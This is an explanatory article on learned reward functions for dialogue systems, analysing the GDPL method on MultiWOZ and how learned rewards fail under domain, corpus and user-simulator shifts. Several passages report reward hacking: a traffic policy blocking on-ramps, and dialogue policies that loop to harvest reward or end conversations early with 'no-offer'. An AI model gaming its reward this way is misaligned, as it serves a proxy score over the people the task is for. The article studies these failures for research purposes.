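# How learned dialogue rewards fail when the domain, corpus or user simulator changes, and what information bottlenecks do about it

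## What a learned dialogue reward is and how its conditions of use can change

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people. Task-oriented systems do a specific job, such as booking a hotel or looking up a bus, and a good conversation gets that job done. Chat assistants respond to whatever a person brings up. Engineers can train both kinds by reinforcement learning. The program tries different responses in conversation, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to give responses like those that scored well.

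That score can come from a formula written by hand, or it can be fit to data, either recorded human conversations or people's choices between two answers. A score fit to data is called a learned reward. Like any statistical estimate, it comes from a particular sample, in this case of topics, users and judges. It can be accurate on that sample and misleading on another, and training a system to score well on it tends to produce conversations that the sample never contained.

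### One hotel booking, turn by turn

*Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) gives a short example of the task. A user asks for a cheap five-star hotel. There isn't one, so the system offers a three-star hotel instead. The user would rather pay a bit more for four stars, and adds that they need parking. The system finds a moderately priced four-star hotel with parking. Suppose the user then books the room and asks for the phone number and postcode, and that the whole exchange takes four turns, each consisting of one user remark and one system reply.

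Most commercial systems handle this with a pipeline of four components, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A language-understanding module turns the user's sentence into dialogue acts, which are structured labels for what a turn does. "I need parking" becomes roughly *hotel, inform, parking, yes*, which gives a domain, an intention, a slot (an attribute in the database) and a value. A state tracker then updates its record of the conversation. In the system of Takanobu and colleagues, this record holds the user's latest acts, the system's previous acts, the constraints so far and the number of matching database entries. The dialogue policy, the part being trained, maps the record to the next act. After the first request, the record shows zero matches, and the policy has to choose between reporting this,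 asking a question and offering something else. A generation module puts the chosen act into words.

The "user" in training is normally another program, because reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations and real people are slow and expensive. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal, keeps a stack of things to say and follows rules. A data-driven simulator is a neural network trained on human conversations to produce the next user turn.

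After each turn $t$ the policy receives a reward $r_t$, and the update step adjusts its parameters to raise the expected total over a conversation of $T$ turns:

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) sets it to 0.99. The policy update has no information about what a good booking is other than these rewards, so if offering three-star hotels earns a high reward, the policy will offer more of them.

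### From hand-written to learned rewards

The usual hand-written reward subtracts a little for every turn and adds a lot for success. Casanueva and colleagues used 20 points for a successful dialogue minus the number of turns, so the four-turn hotel booking scores 16, and a dialogue that the user abandons after two turns scores minus 2. The hand-written baselines in Takanobu and colleagues' experiments used 80 points for success and minus 40 for failure, and also subtracted one point per turn.

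The formula is simple, but using it requires knowing whether the dialogue succeeded. A simulator stores the user's goal, whereas a real caller doesn't supply it in full and may change it partway through, as the hotel guest did with the parking. Asking users afterwards is also unreliable, because paid users often give inaccurate ratings and real users often hang up without giving any. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a paid user who was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user asked only for the phone number, got it and rated the call a success, but the check against the instructions marked it a failure.

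The large reward comes at the end of the dialogue, so the policy is slow to learn which of its earlier actions led to it. The penalty for each turn also encourages the policy to rush, since it can save a turn by booking the three-star hotel without asking.

Su and colleagues replaced only the success check and kept the penalty per turn. Their model predicted from the whole conversation whether the task had succeeded, and the system asked the user only when the prediction was uncertain. Other work learned the whole reward, in two main ways.

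The first family consists of reward estimators fitted to human dialogues. Many use inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the people in the recordings acted well and looks for a reward under which their behaviour scores highly. Takanobu and colleagues did this adversarially, raising the score of human acts and lowering the score of the current policy's acts. This gives a reward at every turn and needs no success labels. The assumption that people acted well may not hold, because, as Su and colleagues point out, a human clerk may not act optimally, especially when speech recognition is poor.

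The second family, reward models, is standard for chat assistants. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. For the guest who wants four stars and parking, one reply might name a suitable hotel and the other might forget the parking. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

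$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the choices that people made, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the good hotel reply scores 2 points above the bad one, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the bad reply scores 2 points higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A score of 5 means that the response should beat one that scores 4 for the same prompt, not that the response is good.

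### MultiWOZ and its yardsticks

Takanobu and colleagues took their human dialogues from MultiWOZ, a corpus from the University of Cambridge. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected it by the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one person plays the user and another plays the system. The person playing the system acted as a clerk and searched the database through a form. The 1,249 crowd workers produced 10,438 typed dialogues across seven domains: attractions, hospitals, police, hotels, restaurants, taxis and trains. Of these dialogues, 7,032 cover two to five domains. Each user followed a written goal, such as booking a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi for three people and five nights. Some goals began with a request that nothing in the database could satisfy, then gave a fallback.

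Three measures are common for policies in this setting, and Takanobu and colleagues define them as follows. Inform F1 combines recall, the share of requested items of information that the system gave, with precision, the share of given items that the user had requested. If the hotel guest asks for the phone number and postcode and the system gives both plus the street address, recall is 1, precision is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. Match rate measures bookings. A domain scores 1 if the booked entity meets all the user's constraints and 0 if the system fails to book anything, and the session's score is the average over domains. If the guest gets a suitable hotel room but not the restaurant table they also wanted, the match rate is 0.5. The third measure is success, which requires inform recall and match rate to both be 1.

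All three require knowing the user's goal. Researchers can therefore use them to check a learned reward in the laboratory, where the goal is recorded, but not to replace it once the system is deployed.

### Four ways the conditions change

Let $P$ be the distribution of conversations the reward was learned from, and $Q$ the distribution it later has to score. The conversations can differ between $P$ and $Q$, and so can the score that a given conversation deserves. Zhao uses the standard terms covariate shift, when the inputs change but the rule from input to label stays the same, and concept shift, when the rule itself changes.

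A new domain usually changes both the inputs and the rule for judging them. Moving from hotels to trains replaces star ratings and parking with departure times, but the rule is still to give people what they asked for. Moving from hotels to casual chat changes the rule as well. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) notes that the ideal task-oriented dialogue meets the goal in as few exchanges as possible, whereas developers of conversational agents want longer dialogues. A reward that has learned to favour brevity would therefore score casual chat wrongly.

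A new corpus changes the reward's inputs, even within one domain. Budzianowski and colleagues observe that people who talk to an existing machine may simplify their language to suit it, so recordings of such calls differ from conversations between two people. If the new corpus also follows different labelling rules, the correct scores change too. New annotators can change the scores even when the conversations stay the same. Deriu and colleagues report an experiment by Ultes and others that compared users' ratings of their own dialogues with ratings by outside experts. The two sets of ratings correlated fairly well, at 0.66, but a classifier trained on the experts' ratings predicted the users' ratings with a recall, averaged over the rating levels, of only 0.34, compared with 0.50 for a classifier trained on users' ratings.

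A new user simulator changes the reward's inputs. Casanueva and colleagues built an "unfriendly" simulated user that volunteers hardly any information. On a laptop-shopping task, one learning algorithm's success rate fell from 68% with standard users to 40% with unfriendly ones, even though it trained and was tested with the same type of user in each case. The correct verdict on a finished conversation does not depend on who played the user, but a turn-level reward that represents eventual success can need different values when the simulator changes. For example, offering the three-star hotel is sensible with a simulator that tends to accept alternatives but wastes a turn with one that never does.

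The fourth change is caused by the policy's own learning. As the policy learns, its conversations become less like those the reward was learned from, so the reward's inputs change while the correct score for any given conversation stays the same. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from traffic control. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive the way people drive. A policy trained to maximise average speed had its cars block the motorway on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway flow freely and left everyone on the ramps stuck. Human drivers almost never do this, so ordinary traffic had not revealed the flaw in the measure.

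This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended goal. Formal definitions differ. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and prove that over all randomised policies this holds only in trivial cases, such as a constant reward. Laidlaw and colleagues set a weaker condition, that the stand-in correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. They define hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. In their language-model experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the base policy scored 16.4 and unrestrained optimisation lowered this to 9.2.

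### The generalisation gap

All four changes fit one expression. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r_P$ and $r_Q$ the right scores under the two conditions, and $\ell$ a measure of error. The generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(\hat r(x),r_Q(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(\hat r(x),r_P(x))\big]$$

For the drifting policy, $Q$ describes the policy's current behavior. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) accordingly measures misalignment as the average absolute reward error over the states and actions the policy visits.

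Held-out accuracy estimates the error under $P$, because the held-out conversations come from $P$, but it puts almost no limit on the error under $Q$. Suppose a reward estimator judges 95 of 100 held-out hotel dialogues correctly, for an estimated error rate of 5%, and its five mistakes are all dialogues in which the system booked a room without asking and still got a high score. A policy trained on this estimator is rewarded for booking without asking. If it does so every time, the error rate becomes 100%, even though the estimator hasn't changed. The problem is worse for conversations that $P$ never produces. Zhao proves that two sets of right answers can agree on all the training data and disagree completely outside it, so no learner that sees only the training data can be sure of doing well whichever set is correct.

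Laidlaw and colleagues put a number on how far good agreement under $P$ carries. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between learned and true reward on the base policy's behaviour, $g$ the policy's gain in learned reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ a measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

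With a correlation of 0.9 and $\chi^2=1$, the first 0.44 standard deviations of apparent gain do not guarantee any real improvement. At $\chi^2=100$, this threshold rises to 4.4 standard deviations. This is why developers commonly penalise a chat model for moving away from its starting point.

A reward model's accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, strongly predicts how well it picks the best of several ready-made answers. The paper reports that for reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning. Training applies the reward only to the policy's own outputs, which may differ greatly from the benchmark's. Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences,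 and the paper proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's likely outputs nearly equal scores.

### Spurious features and mutual information

Errors that stay hidden under $P$ often come from a spurious feature, a property that correlates with good scores in the training data but doesn't make a dialogue good. Length is an obvious candidate. Su and colleagues plotted their network's representations of 650 restaurant dialogues and found that length was one of the most prominent features. The successful dialogues averaged fewer than ten turns. An estimator could learn from such data that short dialogues are successful, and be right most of the time. It would then rate a hasty three-star booking above the four-turn conversation that got the guest parking. It would also do poorly on MultiWOZ, where dialogues about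 one domain average 8.9 turns and those about several average 15.4 because there is more to do.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another, in bits. The result of a hidden fair coin toss is uncertain by one bit. A friend's report of the result carries one bit of information if the friend looks and always tells the truth, and none if the friend ignores the coin and says heads or tails at random. If the friend is right nine times in ten, the report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53. In general $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. Mutual information doesn't show whether one variable causes the other, and a dialogue's length can carry a good deal of information about its success in one corpus and none in the next.

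## A reward learned from human bookings and tried with two user simulators

In 2019, Takanobu and colleagues presented Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL), which learns a reward from the MultiWOZ recordings and trains a dialogue policy on that reward at the same time. The policy completed 86.5% of its tasks with a rule-based simulated user and 19.7% with a neural one. The researchers nonetheless took the neural result as a sign that GDPL had learned a more robust reward than an earlier system. The experiment can't really show that, because of how the training works.

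### Getting a reward out of recordings

GDPL removes the values from the dialogue acts, so telling a guest that a hotel is in the north is the same act as telling them it is in the centre. A database lookup fills in the value afterwards. A recorded conversation $\tau$ becomes a list of pairs $(s_t,a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state tracker's record at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the set of acts in the clerk's reply.

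Too many rewards make the clerks' behaviour look good: if every act earns zero, every clerk is optimal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gets round this by treating the reward as a description of how probable each conversation is:

$$p_\omega(\tau)=\frac{e^{R_\omega(\tau)}}{Z_\omega},\qquad R_\omega(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_\omega(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the adjustable parameters, and $Z_\omega$ is the sum of $e^{R_\omega}$ over all possible conversations, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A conversation with a reward one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded conversations as probable as possible. The all-zero reward now does badly because it spreads the probability evenly over all possible conversations, most of which are nonsense. The clerks may also make mistakes, as long as bad conversations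 are rarer than good ones.

Nobody can compute $Z_\omega$, since it runs over all conversations, so GDPL uses the current policy's conversations for comparison instead. If $f_\omega(s,a)$ is the estimator's score for one pair, the estimator maximises

$$J_f(\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{human}}\big[f_\omega(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[f_\omega(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy. Suppose there is no cheap five-star hotel, and the clerks mostly tell the user so, while the policy mostly books a three-star hotel without asking. The score for telling the user then goes up, and the score for booking without asking goes down. Where the policy and the clerks behave alike, the two terms cancel. Because no success labels are used, $f$ measures how much more an act resembles the clerks' behaviour than the current policy's.

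The policy, for its part, should produce conversations with the probabilities in $p_\omega$. Bringing the two distributions together amounts to maximising the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is a measure of its randomness. For a single turn, this gives the reward

$$\hat r(s,a)=f_\omega(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The second term gives a larger bonus to acts that the policy rarely chooses. An act with probability 0.9 gets an extra 0.1, and one with probability 0.05 gets an extra 3.0. Several replies are often equally good, and without the bonus the policy could settle on one of them.

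GDPL first trains the policy to imitate the human conversations, in five passes over the data. In each round of training after that, it samples some human conversations and has the policy converse with the user simulator. It updates the estimator on both sets, uses it to score every turn the policy took, and then updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives no extra credit for changing an act's probability by more than a set fraction in one update, here 20%. Because the estimator is trained partly on conversations with the simulator, the simulator affects the reward as well as the policy.

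### Splitting the reward so that it might transfer

GDPL builds $f$ from two small networks, $g$ and $h$:

$$f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=g(s_t,a_t)+\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)$$

The design comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tested on mazes and simulated robots. AIRL relies on an older result about shaping, which means adding $\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)$ to a reward, where $h$ is any function of the state. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because whatever is added for reaching a state is subtracted on the next turn. Recordings of good behaviour therefore can't show whether a learned reward includes shaping.

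Shaping does no harm until the environment changes. A reward that depends only on the state and the act can contain shaping only if it has built in an assumption about where the act leads. If guests usually accept alternatives, such a reward credits the offer of a three-star hotel for the booking that usually follows, and it still gives that credit when the guests are replaced by ones who always refuse. The user's reply makes up much of the next state in a dialogue, so a new simulator is a new environment in this sense. The hope is that $h$ absorbs the shaping and $g$ keeps only what is worth wanting. A developer could then keep $g$, discard $h$ and train a new policy for different users.

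Fu and colleagues prove that this works if the true reward and $g$ both depend on the state alone and the environment links its states closely enough. They also prove that a learned reward that is right in every environment must depend on the state alone. GDPL's $g$ also takes the act as an input, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. When Fu and colleagues moved a wall in a maze, an agent using rewards based on state and act took its old path, which was now blocked, while an agent using the state-only reward reached the goal. A four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs scored 130.3 when it relearned to move with a transferred state-only reward, compared with 315.5 with the true reward and −58.8 with an imitated policy carried over directly.

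The condition on the environment later turned out to be too weak. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample with three states. The first state leads to either of the other two, and neither of those has an exit. This environment meets the original condition, yet AIRL can't recover the reward. A dialogue model has the same structure if it has one final state for guests who get their room and another for guests who hang up.

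Takanobu and colleagues trained their policy on all of $f$ and report no experiment that transfers $g$ alone to another simulator.

### Results with the rule-based simulator

The agenda simulator builds each goal slot by slot, sampling slots by their frequency in the corpus, and sometimes adds a first request that is bound to fail. The neural simulator, VHUS (Variational Hierarchical User Simulator), encodes the goal and the system's turns so far, then generates the user's next dialogue acts. Both simulators exchange dialogue acts directly with the policy, so neither tests language understanding.

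Takanobu and colleagues compared GDPL with several other policies. Two of them, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and ACER, used the hand-written reward. Another was the Adversarial Learning Dialog Model (ALDM), which Bing Liu and Ian Lane published in 2018. ALDM also learns its reward by contrasting human and machine dialogues, but its network takes the whole session as input and gives a single reward at the end. All figures in the table are percentages.

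| | Agenda: inform F1 | Agenda: match rate | Agenda: success | VHUS: inform F1 | VHUS: match rate | VHUS: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACER, hand-written reward | 78.0 | 62.8 | 50.8 | 55.1 | 33.1 | 18.6 |
| PPO, hand-written reward | 83.3 | 69.1 | 59.1 | 56.3 | 33.1 | 18.3 |
| ALDM | 81.2 | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.4 | 24.2 | 16.4 |
| GDPL | 95.0 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 52.6 | 36.2 | 19.7 |
| Human dialogues | 66.9 | 95.3 | 75.0 | – | – | – |

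With the agenda simulator, GDPL performs best by a wide margin. PPO uses the same policy network and differs only in its reward, so the 27-point gap comes from the learned reward. Part of the gap is due to timing, since success dropped to 76.4% when the researchers withheld GDPL's turn-by-turn rewards and gave their sum at the end of the session. That is still 17 points above the result with the hand-written reward, even though that reward has access to the user's real goal.

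ALDM did much better on goals with three domains than on goals with two. The researchers traced this to the taxi domain, which has the fewest slots and appears mostly in three-domain conversations. A reward for taxi bookings is easy to learn, and ALDM seems to have learned little beyond it.

GDPL's reward separated good sessions from bad ones. The 865 successful test sessions earned an average total of 11.2, and the 135 failures earned −71.6. Length may explain some of this gap, which makes it weaker evidence that the estimator learned what success is. Most of the long sessions failed, and in the paper's example the first five turns all score below zero. A session that stays in low-scoring states for many turns will accumulate a large negative total whatever the estimator has learned about bookings. The reward in that example also climbs steadily, from −0.94 when the system reports three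 matching restaurants to 1.1 when it gives the train number, but so would a score that only tracked how far the conversation had got.

### Why people score below the machine

The human row comes from MultiWOZ's test conversations. Takanobu and colleagues label it an upper bound, but it isn't one, because GDPL beats it by 11.5 points.

Success requires full inform recall, and the human conversations reached only 86.75%. The researchers suggest that users forgot to ask for some of the items on their lists, like the paid caller in the previous section who never asked for the restaurant's address. The metric counts such a conversation as a failure even if the clerk answered every question. The clerks also volunteered information, and only 54.43% of what they supplied was on the list, which lowers inform F1 but doesn't affect success. An agenda simulator works through its stack of requests, and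 in one printed example it keeps asking a PPO-trained policy for a hotel's area long after a person would have given up.

GDPL's 86.5% success rate and the clerks' 75.0% come from different users as well as different systems, since the clerks served forgetful people while GDPL served a program that follows its list. The clerks lead on match rate, 95.3% to 83.9%. The success metric measures whether the two sides together completed a checklist, so a policy can score higher than people without being better at the clerk's job.

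### The neural simulator and the claim of robustness

Every method does far worse with VHUS. GDPL still has the highest success rate, and Takanobu and colleagues conclude that it has learned "a more robust reward function than ALDM". That would be important, because it would mean that a learned reward still worked when the user simulator changed.

The gaps are small. If each success rate rests on 1,000 conversations, as GDPL's agenda result does, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 1.7 points. GDPL's leads of 1.4 points over PPO and 1.1 over ACER could easily be due to chance. Its 3.3-point lead over ALDM is just under two standard errors, and that doesn't count variation between training runs. GDPL also has the lowest inform F1 of the four. If robustness means maintaining performance when the user simulator changes, GDPL was the least robust, keeping 23% of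 its agenda success rate, compared with 27% for ALDM, 31% for PPO and 37% for ACER.

The reward was probably not carried over from one simulator to the other, either. The paper doesn't state that the policies were retrained with VHUS, but it implies this by saying that VHUS makes it "more laborious for the dialog policy to learn a proper strategy". GDPL updates its reward estimator in every round, using conversations with the current simulator. If the policies were retrained, the two GDPL results come from different rewards, and the comparison tests how well the training method copes with a difficult simulator rather than how well a fixed reward copes with a new one.

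VHUS is also a poor simulator. Takanobu and colleagues report that it sometimes loses track of the dialogue acts and often responds unreasonably. PPO's success rate fell from 59.1% to 18.3% with VHUS, even though its hand-written reward checks finished conversations against the simulator's actual goal and so can't be wrong about whether they succeeded. Most of that fall must come from the environment. GDPL's fall combines this effect with any errors in its learned reward, and the published figures can't separate the two.

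VHUS may have damaged the reward as well. The estimator's input includes the user's latest act. If VHUS produces acts that no MultiWOZ user would at that point, the estimator can distinguish the policy's conversations from human ones by the user's acts alone. It can then give those states low rewards whatever the system does, which leaves the policy with little to learn from.

A proper test would freeze the reward estimator learned with the agenda simulator and use it to train a new policy with a second simulator that behaves sensibly. It would then compare that policy with one trained on the true success signal with the same second simulator.

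### The human preference test

Takanobu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare GDPL with ACER, PPO and ALDM. They used 100 goals for each of the three comparisons, and three workers judged every pair of conversations. On task success, GDPL won 59 of the comparisons with PPO, lost 10 and drew the rest. Against ALDM, it won 61 and lost 15. Its wins on efficiency and quality were also significant, except on quality against ACER.

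The workers only read conversations between each policy and the agenda simulator, though, and didn't talk to the systems themselves. Hand-written templates had turned the acts into sentences. The workers judged GDPL's conversations to be better, which supports the agenda results but provides no evidence about VHUS or how GDPL would do with real guests.

### Reruns and later policies

Other tests of GDPL have given very different figures. *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2020) reports a success rate of 81.7% for GDPL, averaged over five runs. An adversarial method without GDPL's reward structure reached 80.5%. A policy with a better-designed output layer and no learned reward, which only imitated the recordings, reached 86.3%. Crowd workers nevertheless preferred GDPL's conversations to the imitation policy's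 by 50 to 42, with 8 ties, so the higher success rate didn't bring a better experience.

The same researchers also tested training on a tenth of the human dialogues. This isolates reward error better than the test with VHUS, because the simulator stays the same. Plain imitation with GDPL's policy network succeeded 31.7% of the time. Further training with the GDPL reward lowered this to 21.2%, which shows that a reward estimator trained on too few human dialogues can be worse than none.

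In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) placed language-understanding and generation modules between the policy and an agenda simulator. GDPL's success rate was 54.1%, against 80.9% for a policy made of hand-written rules. On goals with three domains, it was 21%, against 69% for the hand-written policy. The hand-written policy had a 62% success rate when tested with people, but GDPL wasn't included in that trial.

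When the dialogue acts go straight to the simulator, the results are better but still inconsistent. Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, report 92.1% for GDPL with a standard agenda simulator, and 84.2% for imitation alone. thu-coai's *ConvLab-2*, a toolkit from the same university group, lists 58% for GDPL and 89% for PPO, which reverses the order in the 2019 paper. According to the toolkit's documentation, these figures come from an older version of the code. *Enhancing End-to-End Multi-Task Dialogue Systems* (2024) suggests faults in the library or badly chosen default settings as possible causes. GDPL's advantage over a hand-written reward therefore depends heavily on the implementation.

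Dialogue policies have changed a great deal since 2019. GDPL's policy was a network with two hidden layers that chose from a fixed set of acts, 166 according to Li and colleagues. The toolkit's successor, ConvLab, still lists GDPL among the policies it maintains, but it no longer lists VHUS among its user simulators, which are now a rule-based one and two newer models, TUS and GenTUS. In chat assistants and agents, the policy is a language model that writes its own replies. OpenRLHF, a library for training such models, covers multi-turn conversations and tasks, and in September 2026 it added an algorithm meant for agents. It still lists PPO among its methods.

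## Policies that repeat themselves or end the conversation early

GDPL updates its reward estimator in every round, using both the human dialogues and the policy's latest conversations. To test the effect of these updates, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, trained an estimator on the human dialogues alone, froze it, and then used its rewards to train a policy. The policy learned to repeat itself. With the updates, the repetition faded, but the policy later began ending conversations too soon.

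### Why a frozen reward favours loops

In the researchers' example, a user asks for details of a restaurant, the system asks whether they would like to try it, and the two keep repeating this exchange. The researchers call this a loop dialogue and define it as one in which the same state and act occur together more than once, so that $(s_t,a_t)=(s_{t+n},a_{t+n})$ for some turn $t$ and some $n>0$. Loops are hard to leave because GDPL's record of the conversation doesn't change when both sides repeat themselves, so the policy gets the same input each time and chooses its reply with the same probabilities.

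GDPL normally raises the scores of human state–act pairs and lowers those of the policy's pairs. Without the policy's half, the objective is just

$$\max_\omega\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{human}}\big[f_\omega(s,a)\big]$$

Nothing here limits the scores, so the ideal solution gives every pair in the corpus an infinite score. Training stops well short of that, but Shimoyama and colleagues argue that it leaves all the human pairs with similar, high scores. The bonus for unlikely acts, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, can't be negative either, so each human-like turn adds to the total.

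Suppose every such turn earns 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.99, a dialogue of $T$ turns earns

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}0.99^{t}=\frac{1-0.99^{T}}{0.01}$$

A dialogue that books the hotel in 8 turns earns about 7.7 points, while one that keeps repeating an offer until the 40-turn limit earns about 33.1. A success bonus wouldn't easily fix this, because it would have to exceed 27 points for finishing on turn 8 to beat looping to the limit, and about 99 points if the policy could loop first and book on the last turn.

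A policy can learn to repeat itself even if the reward estimator judges each turn sensibly. Offering a restaurant to a user who has asked about it is reasonable, but the estimator scores one state-action pair at a time, and the tenth offer is the same input as the first. A state that recorded more of the conversation would at least distinguish the repeats. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) included in the state a count of how often the user had repeated the last act.

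Shimoyama and colleagues tested their argument on MultiWOZ with the agenda simulator. They trained each policy for 50 epochs of roughly 1,024 turns, with five random seeds, and ran 1,000 test dialogues after every epoch. With the frozen estimator, loop dialogues became more common during training and the average dialogue got longer. With GDPL's usual updates, loop dialogues became less common, the average dialogue got shorter, and the success rate was higher.

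A policy can loop without hacking its reward. The PPO policy that Takanobu and colleagues trained on the hand-written reward also got stuck, giving a hotel's name each time the simulated user asked for its area. It lost a point on each of those turns, so it was failing to learn the right answer, not exploiting the reward. The policy trained with the frozen estimator is a clearer case of hacking because its loops increased as it learned to earn more reward.

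### How updating the estimator stops them

GDPL's full objective can be rewritten as a sum over all pairs:

$$\sum_{s,a} f_\omega(s,a)\,\big(p_{\text{human}}(s,a)-p_\pi(s,a)\big)$$

Training raises the estimator's score for any pair that is more common in the human dialogues than in the policy's, and lowers the rest. If the policy spends 35 of its 40 turns on one offer, the pair containing that offer is far more common in its conversations than in the human ones. The pair's score becomes strongly negative, so repeating the offer lowers the policy's total reward.

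This works only because GDPL's scores can be negative. Many imitation methods use the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a move came from the expert, and this is never below zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while a looping agent returns to the first state once before finishing. Suppose the estimator has been fully updated on the looping agent's moves. In base-10 logarithms, the reward is then 0 for the step back, 0.30 for the step forward and 0.48 for reaching the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the loop earns 1.06. The estimator identifies the bad step perfectly, but the lowest reward it can give is 0, so the step back goes unpenalized and the agent is rewarded twice for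 the step forward.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that an agent can collect more reward by looping than by finishing, which they call survival bias. This can happen when a perfect discriminator gives a fixed reward for each expert move and nothing for other moves, and the discount factor is at least 0.618. Dialogue researchers normally use a discount factor of 0.99.

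### Hanging up on "no-offer"

After about epoch 10, GDPL's success rate began to fall, and more and more of its dialogues ended with *no-offer*, the act that tells the user nothing matches. The agenda simulator ends the dialogue as soon as it receives this act, before the user can ask the remaining questions or make the remaining bookings. Updating the estimator on the policy's own output had removed one way of gaining reward without completing the task, but the policy then learned to do so by using *no-offer*.

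A human clerk can continue the conversation after *no-offer* by suggesting an alternative, such as the three-star hotel. The clerks in the MultiWOZ recordings used the act where it was helpful, so an estimator trained on those recordings can reasonably score it highly, even though it leads to a different result in the simulator.

Shimoyama and colleagues attribute the failure to mode collapse, a known problem of adversarial training in which a model reproduces only a few of the patterns in its data. In this case, the policy would favor a small set of acts and neglect others, such as making a reservation when one is possible. To test this, they removed every dialogue containing *no-offer* from the human data and retrained GDPL, and the drop in performance did not occur.

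So the failure depends on the human examples of *no-offer*, but that doesn't establish mode collapse as the cause. The policy might also have been ending dialogues to avoid negative rewards. A finished dialogue earns nothing further, so if each remaining turn earns −1, six more turns earn a discounted total of about −5.9, while ending the dialogue earns 0. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this problem in AIRL, the method GDPL builds on. Early in training, the estimator can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so its rewards tend to be negative and agents often learn to finish early. GDPL's failed sessions had strongly negative totals, which suggests that the policy could gain a lot by ending a conversation that was going badly. Removing the *no-offer* dialogues would prevent this too, because the act would then appear only in the policy's conversations and the estimator would lower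 its score.

The timing counts somewhat against this explanation, since Kostrikov and colleagues' effect occurs early in training and the *no-offer* endings increased later. But mode collapse doesn't fully explain the results either. If updates suppress any pair that the policy overuses, they should have suppressed *no-offer*. One possible reason they didn't is that a loop can fill dozens of turns, whereas *no-offer* can happen only once per dialogue. If dialogues lasted eight turns and a fifth of them ended with *no-offer*, it would make up only 2.5% of the policy's turns, leaving the estimator much less to correct.

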